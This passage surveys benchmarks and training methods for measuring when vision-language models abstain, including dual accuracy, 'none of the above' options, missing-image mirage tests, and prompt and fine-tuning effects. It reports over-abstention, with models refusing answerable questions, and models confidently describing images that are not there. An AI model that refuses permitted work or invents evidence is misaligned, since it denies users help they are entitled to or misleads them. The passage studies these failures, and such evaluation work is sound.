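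Even with indisputable questions, a model can achieve high abstention recall by abstaining on everything. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens. It uses 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of surreal scenes, hybrids of animals and objects, and fictional characters. One question asks what a robotic horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The prompt told the models to return the number 5 if their answer would amount to "unknown" or "uncertain".

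LLaVA 7B, a small open model, abstained on 96.7% of these unanswerable questions, the highest rate of the four models tested. But it also abstained on 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2, given with the same kind of prompt, because it returned 5, which counted as abstaining, to almost everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate on the unanswerable questions, about 60%, but abstained on only 15% of the answerable ones. Despite its lower rate on the unanswerable questions, Gemini was the one of these two models that could tell them from answerable ones.

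LLaVA's result also depended on whether the prompt listed possible answers. When it listed four, all of them wrong, LLaVA abstained on 0% to 4% of the questions, depending on the type of picture, and mostly chose the first answer. Without the list, it abstained on 95% to 98%. Neither result is strong evidence of whether LLaVA recognised that the questions were unanswerable.

VisionTrap also has weaknesses. One of its questions is how Zeus generates electricity, and someone who knows Greek myth could reply that the Cyclopes made his thunderbolts. Saadat and colleagues counted as answers some replies that rejected the question outright, for example by calling its premise nonsensical.

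### Matched pairs and dual accuracy

Adding a set of answerable questions exposes a model like LLaVA, but the two sets may differ in more than answerability. VisionTrap's pictures are mostly surreal and VQA v2's are everyday photographs, so a model could separate them by style rather than by whether it can answer. A matched pair avoids this by changing only one part of an answerable item.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built such pairs from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual abilities. Their benchmark, MM-UPD, has 2,095 unsolvable questions. They made 820 of these by deleting the correct option, 919 by replacing the whole list of options with one from another question, and 356 by replacing the image with an unrelated one. They then checked the questions by hand and removed any that still had a reasonable answer.

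The main score is *dual accuracy*. For pair i, let S be 1 if the model gets the solvable version right and 0 otherwise, and let U be the same for the unsolvable version. With N pairs,

dual accuracy = (1/N) × Σ SᵢUᵢ.

The product is 1 only when the model gets both versions right. A model that always abstains has S = 0 on every pair, and one that always picks a listed option has U = 0 on every pair, so both score zero. If LLaVA behaved on such pairs as it did in Saadat and colleagues' test, its dual accuracy could not exceed 2.8%, the share of answerable questions it tried to answer. The average of its rates on the answerable and unanswerable halves would still be about 50%.

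Dual accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on either half, but those two accuracies alone don't determine it. If a model gets 80% of the solvable versions and 60% of the unsolvable ones right, its dual accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same pairs. An evaluator therefore has to keep the results for each pair.

The table compares dual accuracy, when the prompt gave no hint that a question might be unsolvable, with ordinary accuracy on the solvable versions.

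| Model | Correct option deleted: ordinary / dual (%) | Options replaced: ordinary / dual (%) | Image replaced: ordinary / dual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 / 0.6 | 70.8 / 7.0 | 68.8 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 / 53.2 | 80.2 / 56.7 | 80.9 / 53.4 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 / 49.0 | 75.8 / 61.2 | 75.3 / 62.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered about 70% of the ordinary questions correctly but almost never got both questions in a pair right. The two stronger models scored 13 to 31 points lower on pairs than on ordinary questions. Part of each gap comes from the prompts, because Miyai and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy with an instruction to reply with only the option's letter, which they had found improved accuracy. They also repeated each question with the options in rotated order and required a correct response every time, so one wrong response could fail a pair.

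A low dual accuracy doesn't show whether a model invented answers, abstained too much or lacked the knowledge to answer the solvable version, so accuracy on the solvable and unsolvable items should be reported separately beside it. Accuracy on unsolvable items also differs slightly from abstention recall. When Miyai and colleagues deleted the correct option, they accepted a model's reply if it gave that missing answer anyway. This is sensible because the image still supports the answer, but it means the accuracy counts some committed answers as well as abstentions.

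The three kinds of item should also be scored separately, because a single average can hide differences between them. In *Dr. No*, the feature-adjusting method worked best when the image or the options did not fit the question, but discarding low-confidence answers was still competitive when only the correct option had been removed.

### A "none of the above" option

An evaluator can also put answerable and unanswerable questions in one multiple-choice test and let the model reject every specific option. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this with HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each question has five options, the last of which is "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 candidate questions from detailed annotations of 4,500 images. Four members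 of the team compared every question with its image, deleted 45% and corrected 11%.

That option is correct for 14.57% of the questions, so a model that never chooses it loses at most 14.57 points of overall accuracy. A model that perceives images accurately can therefore rank high even if it rarely chooses that option.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy when a specific option is right (%) | Chose "none" when right (%) | Chose "none" when wrong (%) |
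|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.3 | 81.6 | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0 | 83.0 | 34.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2 | 79.0 | 32.3 | 3.2 |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.6 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 28.6 |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the best of the 27 models at picking a correct specific option, but it failed to choose "none" on almost two thirds of the questions where that was the right answer. Cambrian correctly chose "none" most often, but it also chose it for more than a quarter of the questions that had a correct specific option. The last two columns correspond to abstention recall and the over-abstention rate, which again have to be read together.

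Choosing "none of the above" corresponds only loosely to saying "I don't know". If an image shows a table with a loaf of bread on it and the question asks how many sandwiches are on the table, a model that chooses "none of the above" over every positive number makes a correct claim about the image. A model that can't make out the food has no option that expresses its uncertainty. If it chooses "none of the above" for that reason, the test still marks it right or wrong according to what the image shows. HumbleBench measures how well models reject false statements, and gives no credit for admitting ignorance when a correct option is present.

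Tong and colleagues compared the models with five people, who each answered 50 ordinary HumbleBench questions, including eight where "none" was correct. The participants chose "none" 67.5% of the time when it was correct, and the best model on the same questions chose it 52.5% of the time. The difference is six out of 40 responses, which is only weak evidence that people are better. The participants' answers mostly supported the labels. On 25 ordinary questions that all five people answered, the majority agreed with the label on 21 and disagreed on one, with no majority on the other three.

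In a harder test, the people chose "none" in 62% of 250 responses to questions where every other option was wrong. The 20 open models averaged 24.3% on the same questions, though the strongest, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, reached 60.8%. The people and the models saw slightly different options, because the researchers replaced the correct option with a new false one for the people but only removed it for the models.

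### Clues in the way items are built

Turning an answerable item into an unanswerable one may leave visible traces. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such traces in four benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either only the image or only the question and its options, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have replied. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from this state whether the full item was answerable. If answerability depends on how the question fits the image, neither part alone should be enough to predict it.

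| Benchmark | Text only: average / highest category (%) | Image only: average / highest category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0 / 61.5 | 52.6 / 58.1 |
| MM-UPD | 90.2 / 99.8 | 54.4 / 74.7 |
| TUBench | 68.7 / 77.9 | 60.9 / 99.7 |
| VAD-R | 48.2 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 48.8 |

*TUBench* (2024) contains handwritten unanswerable questions about four kinds of image, including tables. It creates the unanswerable table questions by blanking out cells, and a probe given only the images identified those questions with over 99% accuracy. A model could therefore score well by abstaining whenever a table had a blank cell, even though a blank cell should matter only if the question depends on it.

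He and Chen also treat MM-UPD's 90.2% as leakage, but some of it comes from the design. This part of MM-UPD tests whether a model notices that no option fits the question, which a careful reader can see from the text alone if the question asks for a colour and all the options are cities. The number of options is a less defensible clue. Deleting the correct option leaves the unsolvable version with one option fewer, so a trained model could learn to identify unsolvable questions by counting the options. The replacement method that Tong and colleagues used for their human participants avoids this.

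The probe did little better than 50% on *UNK-VQA* (2023), whose altered images and questions seem to leave fewer clues in either part alone.

A successful probe proves that a clue exists, but it doesn't show that any particular model uses it. There is little reason to expect a model that has never seen TUBench to connect blank cells with abstaining. A model is more likely to use the clue when developers train it on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest, because it can then learn the clue instead of learning to check the evidence.

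He and Chen built a benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs to avoid such clues. An AI model wrote questions with labels and explanations, and an initial filter left 30,386 questions. The researchers trained a probe on the text of the questions and discarded those whose labels it could predict. Of the 8,357 left, 4,066 were labelled "unanswerable". A second model checked these against the photographs and approved only 926, or 23%. The researchers added an equal number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, including a test set of 300.

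The low approval rate is a reason to be cautious about questions that AI models write and label. The text filter may have lowered the rate by keeping mislabelled questions, since the probe fails to predict their labels. When He and Chen checked 100 test items by hand, they judged 93 of the annotations correct.

The models were then tested with two kinds of prompt. One contained only the image and the question, and the other asked the model to judge, yes or no, whether the question was answerable.

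| Models | Task | Treated answerable questions as answerable (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions, or judged them so (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open | Answer | 100.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 open | Judge | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| 3 closed | Answer | 98.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 closed | Judge | 68.4 | 94.9 |

When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, the closed models identified 94.9% of the unanswerable ones, but also labelled nearly a third of the answerable ones unanswerable. When asked to answer the questions, they abstained on only 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. A test with an explicit "unanswerable" option therefore doesn't measure how often models abstain unprompted, which is what most users depend on.

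### Questions with the image removed

Removing the image makes it as obvious as possible that evidence is missing. A model that still describes what it "sees" is inventing the details. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, across 20 categories and sent them to models as plain text. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that did neither.

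The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their mirage rates averaged over 60%. With no image attached, Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and three models asked to identify a celestial object answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to 90–100%. The test is lenient in one respect, because it would count "this might be Mars" as uncertainty although it is a committed answer.

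OpenAI describes a similar test in *Introducing GPT-5*. The company removed all the images from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking enabled.

The 9% is far below the rates in *Mirage*, but the questions and settings differed. Asadi and colleagues also noticed that models acknowledged missing images more often in their makers' chat applications than through the programming interfaces used for testing. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this advantage. Missing-image results therefore depend on the prompt and interface as well as the model.

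Newer models still often fail to acknowledge that a necessary image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 1,116 questions about laboratory data to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with and without the images. Of the 31,248 responses without images, 2,888 (9.2%) acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing. The rate varied widely between models.

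Subtracting this figure from 100% does not give a mirage rate. Han and colleagues counted a response only if it said that evidence was missing and gave no concrete answer, so expressing doubt or refusing in general terms did not count. Their prompt also asked for an answer, so a model that guessed may have been following the instruction. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points without the images, from about 35.5% to 21%. Some guesses were still correct, although the researchers had tried to remove or revise any questions that could be answered from the text alone.

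Removing the images can test the questions as well as the models. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them. Its accuracy without images was lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. Evaluators looking for questions that don't need the image should therefore not rely only on asking a model to guess.

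Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Doing this for three models left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, on which GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random choice among five options, which suggests that the filter overcorrects. It removes questions that a model guessed correctly but could also have answered from the image, and keeps those that every model guessed wrong. The remaining questions can help to compare the three models, as the researchers intend, but accuracy on them understates how well the models interpret images.

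How well a model notices a missing image is also a poor guide to how well it notices that none of the listed answers fits a real image. Tong and colleagues replaced every HumbleBench image with random noise, so that "none of the above" was the only defensible choice. Qwen2.5-VL chose it for 90.5% of these questions, but for only 32.3% of the ordinary questions where "none of the above" was correct. VILA1.5 chose it for only 12.7% of the noise images.

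Partly damaged images can make models more likely to answer. When Zhu and colleagues added visual noise to 250 MoHoBench images, refusal rates generally fell across five models. They suggest that the patterns still visible made the models overconfident. A test with blank or missing images would not have revealed this.

### Questions with insufficient documents

Many systems search for documents before answering, so the evidence they need may be missing from the documents instead of the image. To study this, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 2,775 questions from six existing tests. Most ask about an image but need outside knowledge to answer. The researchers paired each question with useful documents, which contain the answer, and misleading ones, which are related but don't. Some of the documents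 are images.

Each question appeared in four conditions: with no documents, only useful documents, only misleading documents, and a mixture of the two. This extends the matched pair, since the question stays the same while the evidence changes. Models were prompted to rely on the documents, and GPT-4o classified their responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | Useful documents: correct / abstained (%) | Mixture: correct / abstained (%) | Misleading documents: abstained / wrong (%) |
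|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1 / 14.3 | 59.5 / 15.0 | 61.2 / 34.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.8 / 26.3 | 51.0 / 28.5 | 76.1 / 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 / 41.7 | 32.1 / 59.4 | 88.3 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 5.3 | 13.7 / 83.9 |

With only misleading documents, Claude Opus 4 abstained most often, but it also abstained on 41.7% of the questions when it had only useful documents. GPT-5 was much better at using the useful documents but gave three times as many wrong answers when the documents were misleading. A benchmark with only misleading documents would therefore have favoured Claude, and one with only useful documents would have favoured GPT-5.

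Moratelli and colleagues wanted questions that models could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that four open models had all answered incorrectly, excluding any question on which a model abstained. When the same four models took the finished test without documents, they answered 88% to 94% of the questions incorrectly. As with MoHoBench, these error rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions and should not be treated as typical.

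The filter could not remove every question that other models could answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 23.7% of the questions correctly without documents, but only 4.1% with misleading documents. It may have followed the instruction to rely on the documents, or the documents may have misled it. The questions were unanswerable from the documents, so whether GPT-5 should have answered them from memory depends on the instructions. An evaluator therefore has to decide which sources of knowledge a model may use before labelling a question unanswerable.

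## Instructions and training that change how often a model answers

Evaluators also have to decide what to tell a model about abstaining. In one experiment described below, Qwen2.5-VL-7B tried to answer 65% of a set of unanswerable questions when the prompt contained only the image and the question, and 20% when it also included a short instruction. Training a model to abstain can change the rate by a similar amount. A higher abstention rate after either change could mean that the model has become better at recognising unanswerable questions, or that it now abstains more often on all questions.

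### What each instruction measures

| Instruction | What the result measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | How often the model abstains unprompted, which is what most users get | A low rate may reflect a habit of answering, even if the model can detect missing evidence |
| Permission to abstain | How often it abstains when it has no reason to think an answer is compulsory | Mentioning abstention can itself cause abstentions |
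| Warning about errors | How far it shifts when wrong answers have a stated cost | The result is one operating point, which depends on the wording |
| Request for a confidence rating | How well it ranks its own answers, at several thresholds | The ratings have to vary |
| Demand for an answer | How often its best guess is right | The result doesn't show when the model would have abstained |

He and Chen also asked models to judge whether a question was answerable, and the results differed widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions when answering, but when judging it rejected 89.4% of them and accepted 90.1% of the answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 14.6% of the unanswerable questions when answering and rejected 98.7% of them when judging, but it accepted only 38.4% of the answerable ones. The abstention rates alone would not have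 shown that GPT-5.4-mini could tell the two kinds of question apart while Claude Haiku rejected most questions of both kinds.

### A warning and a verifier in MM-AQA

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested several of these options in April 2026 on MM-AQA, whose 2,079 items come from two existing benchmarks. Of these, 553 are science, engineering and medicine items from MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and 1,526 are from MMLongBench-Doc, a test about long documents. The researchers altered slightly under half the items in each part to make them unanswerable.

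They used 22 kinds of alteration, choosing each to fit the question. If a question depended on its image, they masked, cropped, blurred, darkened or partly covered the image. If it depended more on its text, they rewrote it to require unavailable information, or added a contradiction or removed a condition so that several answers were equally defensible. For the documents, they hid pages or passages, changed numbers, distorted table columns, added contradictory captions, swapped units, or changed the question to ask about a period the document did not cover.

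Two AI models then checked every altered item. The researchers rejected an item if both models could still justify an answer, accepted it if both found it unanswerable, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. They rejected 12% of the MMMU items and 17% of the document items. The checkers came from the same model family as models being tested, which Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The filter may have removed some of the items on which such models are most likely to invent an answer, which would make the remaining set easier for those models.

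The benchmark's two main measures are AAC, which is overall accuracy on the answerable items, and UAC, which is abstention recall. Neither gives the over-abstention rate, but the published abstention rate over all items makes it possible to calculate. The MMMU part has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable items. With a warning about errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 21.6% of all 553 items and 41.7% of the unanswerable ones, so the number of answerable items on which it abstained was

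0.216 × 553 − 0.417 × 253 ≈ 14,

or about 5% of 300. The last three columns below come from calculations of this kind.

| MMMU part | AAC (%) | UAC (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Answer rate (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 99.5 | 33 |
| With confidence rating | 57.7 | 26.6 | 8 | 83.7 | 37 |
| With warning about errors | 59.7 | 41.7 | 5 | 78.4 | 41 |
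| With verifier | 38.2 | 82.9 | 50 | 35.0 | 59 |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3 | 4.9 | 1 | 97.0 | 38 |
| With confidence rating | 62.8 | 39.0 | 14 | 74.8 | 46 |
| With warning about errors | 61.8 | 37.2 | 11 | 77.0 | 44 |
| With verifier | 53.6 | 61.7 | 22 | 59.9 | 49 |

The standard prompt allowed the models to abstain but did not urge them to, and they almost never did. The warning, which described consequences for wrong answers, raised Claude's abstention recall from 1.2% to 41.7% and lowered its AAC by only one point. Claude could evidently detect many of the altered items but rarely abstained on them until the prompt included the warning. On the document part, recall also rose, from 17.0% to 71.2%, and AAC fell from 67.3% to 64.6%.

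The warning sometimes reduced AAC by more than the 1–5% that Madhusudhan and colleagues report in their text. Their tables show that GPT-5 lost 6.5 points on the MMMU part, and Claude lost 7.3 when it also had to reason step by step. With the warning, Claude abstained on 71.2% of the unanswerable questions in the document part, although the paper says every model still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

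For the confidence rating, the models rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or lower as abstentions. They chose this cut-off using the test itself, so the figures in the table are somewhat favourable to this method. The rating worked about as well as the warning for GPT-5 but worse for Claude, with lower recall and more over-abstention.

The verifier is a second agent that reads the model's proposed answer and justification, then either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". It raised Claude's recall to 82.9% but also withheld about half of Claude's answers to intact items. Right answers on those items fell from 182 to about 115, and wrong answers from 118 to about 36. Discarding half at random would have left about 91 right and 59 wrong, so the verifier was better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Letting the agents discuss an answer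 for up to three rounds did not help Claude, whose recall was 77.8% with an AAC of 39.3%.

According to the paper's abstract, effective abstention needs training "rather than better prompting or more agents", but one of the paper's baselines weakens this conclusion. Claude scored 62.8% UAC and 64.3% AAC on the MMMU part when prompted to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering, better on both measures than with the standard prompt or the warning. On documents, the same prompt raised UAC to 82.8% but cut AAC to 46.4%, so a prompt that works on one kind of question can cause heavy over-abstention on another.

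Abstention rates also depended on the kind of alteration. With both the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 78.5% of the MMMU questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information but on only 26.2% of those with a masked or cropped image. In the documents, it abstained on 86.4% of the items with hidden evidence and 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when a gap is obvious but attempt an answer when some of the damaged evidence remains. A benchmark's abstention recall therefore depends on how many of its items have obvious gaps, even when the prompt stays the same.

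### Wording and placement

Small changes to an instruction can also have large effects. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, took 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images from MoHoBench and put them to three open models. One condition contained only the image and the question. Six others added one of three instructions, either before or after the question:

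- The evidence instruction asked the model to refuse if the image held too little evidence or the answer was uncertain.
- The safety instruction asked it to withhold help only from harmful requests and to answer benign ones normally. All the questions were benign, so this served as a control.
- The general instruction read: "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why."

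An AI judge separated attempted answers from refusals, which here include all abstentions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence: before / after | Safety: before / after | General: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 / 33.3 | 27.1 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 47.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 / 57.3 | 32.9 / 26.8 | 57.4 / 45.0 |
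| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 / 79.9 | 33.1 / 32.3 | 56.2 / 62.0 |

The evidence and general instructions raised refusals in all 12 comparisons, by 18.4 to 45.2 percentage points. The safety instruction changed them by −2.3 to +13.2 points, so extra text alone does not explain the larger effects. But on InternVL3-2B, the general instruction, which did not mention evidence, caused more refusals than the evidence instruction. Many of these refusals gave no clear reason. When the instruction came before the question, unexplained refusals made up 18.0% of InternVL3-2B's responses with the general instruction and 9.2% with the evidence instruction.

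Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it reduced refusals by about 8 percentage points in both InternVL models but raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen. InternVL3-8B and Qwen refused at nearly the same rate when the instruction came first (65.4% and 65.0%), but their rates differed by more than 22 points when it came last. An evaluator who tried only one placement could mistake the effect of placement for a stable difference or similarity between the models.

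The wording may have contributed, because all three instructions refer to the "following" question or request, which makes sense only if the question comes next. To isolate the effect of placement, Suresh and colleagues would need to repeat the test with wording that fits both positions.

A model can also abstain at the same rate under two prompts but on quite different questions. When the safety instruction moved from before the question to after it, Qwen's refusal rate fell by only 0.8 points, yet Qwen switched between answering and refusing on 14.8% of the questions. These figures imply that 7.8% of the questions changed from a refusal to an answer and 7.0% changed the other way. Across all the models and instructions, moving the instruction switched the model's decision on 13.7% to 23.6% of the questions.

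Every question was unanswerable, so the experiment could not measure how often models refuse answerable questions. About a third of the questions were also subjective or philosophical, and refusing those is not clearly right.

### Training a model to abstain

Suresh and colleagues also trained the three models on 10,000 examples using four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce sample responses, while DPO, ORPO and SimPO train it to favour the preferred response in each pair. With no instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 88–95%, and ORPO had a similar effect. SimPO raised them by only 1 to 6 percentage points. DPO raised Qwen's rate by 54 points but InternVL3-8B's by only 4.5.

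Some of the new refusals also included an attempt to answer. A response like "I can't tell from the image, but it is probably a wedding" still gives the user an unsupported answer. In the worst case, InternVL3-2B after ORPO training, a third of the responses mixed refusal and answer in this way.

To check for over-abstention, Suresh and colleagues asked each trained model to describe each of the 176 images, and none refused. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe almost any picture by choosing what to mention, which it can't do when answering a specific question. Accuracy on part of MMMU changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, with no clear effect for any model. This makes widespread over-abstention on exam-style questions unlikely, but the study did not measure abstention on answerable questions of the kind found in MoHoBench.

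The researchers also raised refusals without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states on questions it refused and on questions it answered, then shifted its internal states by a fixed amount in that direction as it generated new responses. Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and the models refused none of 704 requests to describe images.

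He and Chen could measure over-abstention directly because half of the 300 test questions in VAD-R are answerable. They suspected that ordinary training rewards models for answering even when their internal states indicate that evidence is missing. On a separate set of 326 questions, a simple classifier used Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal state just before it answered to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with a macro-F1 (which weights both kinds equally) of about 91%. This figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the model's best-scoring layer.

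He and Chen's training method, Rep2Act, makes the model write a one-letter decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its explanation and reply. The training penalises wrong decisions, decisions made by a narrow margin, and text that fits the opposite decision better. At test time, the final decision combines the probabilities of the two letters with the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal state. They compared Rep2Act with ordinary fine-tuning on several styles of response.

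| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Answered answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| Short responses | 98.0 | 28.0 |
| Detailed responses | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| Short responses after reasoning | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Rep2Act | 86.7 | 86.0 |

In the first four rows, abstention recall rises only as the answer rate on answerable questions falls. Rep2Act beats the fourth row on both measures, so it made the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as more likely to abstain. It also raised the over-abstention rate from zero to 13.3% (20 of the 150 answerable questions).

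He and Chen nonetheless conclude that the method works "without inducing excessive refusal", because accuracy fell by no more than 0.64 points on three general visual tests. They ran those tests using only the probabilities of the two letters, without the classifier, so the results do not cover the full system. The two results are compatible if training does little harm on ordinary questions and more on answerable questions that closely resemble unanswerable ones.

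Most of the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. After training, the 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 56.8% of TUBench questions, up from 53.3%. On UNK-VQA, its score rose from 50.6% to 55.4%, but abstaining on every question would have scored 53.8%.

Another training method teaches models to decline when an image is missing or doesn't match the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training data almost never contain such cases, so models never learn what to do with them. Their method, TIDE, first trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model to match questions with their correct images. It then trains the model to answer each question when shown the correct image and to decline when shown a blank image, a wrong image of the same type or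 an unrelated image.

Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe in 15 training runs on ten models. A response counts as a mirage if the model answers as if an invalid image supported its answer. On 1,000 new questions, the share of invalid images that led to mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. An AI judge scored the responses, and a comparison with human labels showed that it overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

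The training also made the models abstain more often on correct images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate on these images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four runs that differed only in their random seed, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run on InternVL3-8B reduced mirages to 2.9%, the lowest rate of all, but the model abstained on 44.3% of the correct images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

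Much of the variation between runs came from differences in the models' thresholds for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which reduced one Qwen model's false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted two of the Qwen models to the same false abstention rate, the gap between the models' mirage rates fell from 8.1 points to at most 2.7, so the two had learned to separate valid from invalid images about equally well.

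The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different mixtures of examples, using only the second stage of TIDE and testing on 500 further questions.

| Training examples | Mirage rate (%) | Abstained on correct images (%) | Accuracy on correct images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Correct images only | 96.4 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
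| All four kinds of image | 6.1 | 22.2 | 51.8 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 0.4 | 56.8 |

Fine-tuning only on questions with correct images made the model answer almost everything. Adding examples with blank images taught it to decline to answer when the image was blank, but not when it was the wrong image. Adding unanswerable questions about correct images did little to make it decline in either case. The kinds of missing evidence in the training data thus strongly affect when a model learns to abstain.

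The accuracy column also shows how an evaluator can underestimate over-abstention. Fine-tuning on correct images alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, mostly through practice on the task, but the full mixture raised it only to 51.8%. An evaluator who compared the full mixture only with the untrained model would see a 2.8-point gain and miss the 4.4-point loss. A fair comparison needs a control model that received the same training without the examples of declining.

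An instruction could produce much of the same effect without training. Telling the original Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced its mirage rate to 7.0%, but it also abstained on 38.0% of the correct images (false abstentions). Making it first classify whether the image supported the question reduced the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false abstentions to 71.4%. A model trained with both stages of TIDE had a mirage rate of 6.0% and 29.2% false abstentions, a somewhat better trade-off than the simple instruction.

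### Forced answers

An evaluator who wants to measure what a model can recognise, regardless of its habits or training, can require it to answer every question. If the model complies, the answer rate is 100%, and overall accuracy equals accuracy on answered questions. Zhou and colleagues did not require answers in the main WorldVQA test, and their results show what requiring them could change.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Not attempted (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) |
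|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 |

GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 points lower overall than GPT-5.2, almost entirely because it answered fewer questions. It was wrong on 70% of the questions it did answer, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that it "answers only when certain".

A forced run would show whether GPT-5.1 had skipped the right questions. Let C be its overall accuracy when it may abstain, W the share it withholds, and p its accuracy on the withheld questions when it has to guess. If its other answers stay the same, the forced score is

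F = C + W × p.

If GPT-5.1 had to answer every question, its accuracy (F) would be between 24.5% and 40.8%, depending on its accuracy on the questions it had skipped (p). If p were 29.3%, the same as its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, F would also be 29.3%, and GPT-5.1 would have done no better than skipping questions at random. If F were only 26.1%, p would be about 10%, and GPT-5.1 would have mostly skipped questions it could not answer. Calculating p requires running the model on the same questions twice, once with abstention allowed and once without.

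Published results often include only one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for an open model released in July 2026, has a row called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer":

| Column heading | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (max) | 51.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, w/ fallback) | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 38.5 |

"Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, so GPT-5.5 ran at a different setting from the others. Each score is an average of three runs, according to the footnotes. The card doesn't give the wording of the demand to answer or the share of questions each model answered, so readers cannot tell whether the demand worked.

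The word "fallback" in the heading further complicates the 56.7% score. According to a footnote to a coding test in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) launch post, requests that Claude Fable 5 refused under its usage policy went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. If "fallback" means the same for WorldVQA, the 56.7% is the combined score of both models. For example, if Fable 5 refused a tenth of the questions and Opus 4.8 got 39.1% of those right, Fable 5's accuracy on the rest would be 58.7%, and its score with refusals counted as wrong would be 52.8%. The model card reports how often fallback occurred in some coding tests but not in WorldVQA.

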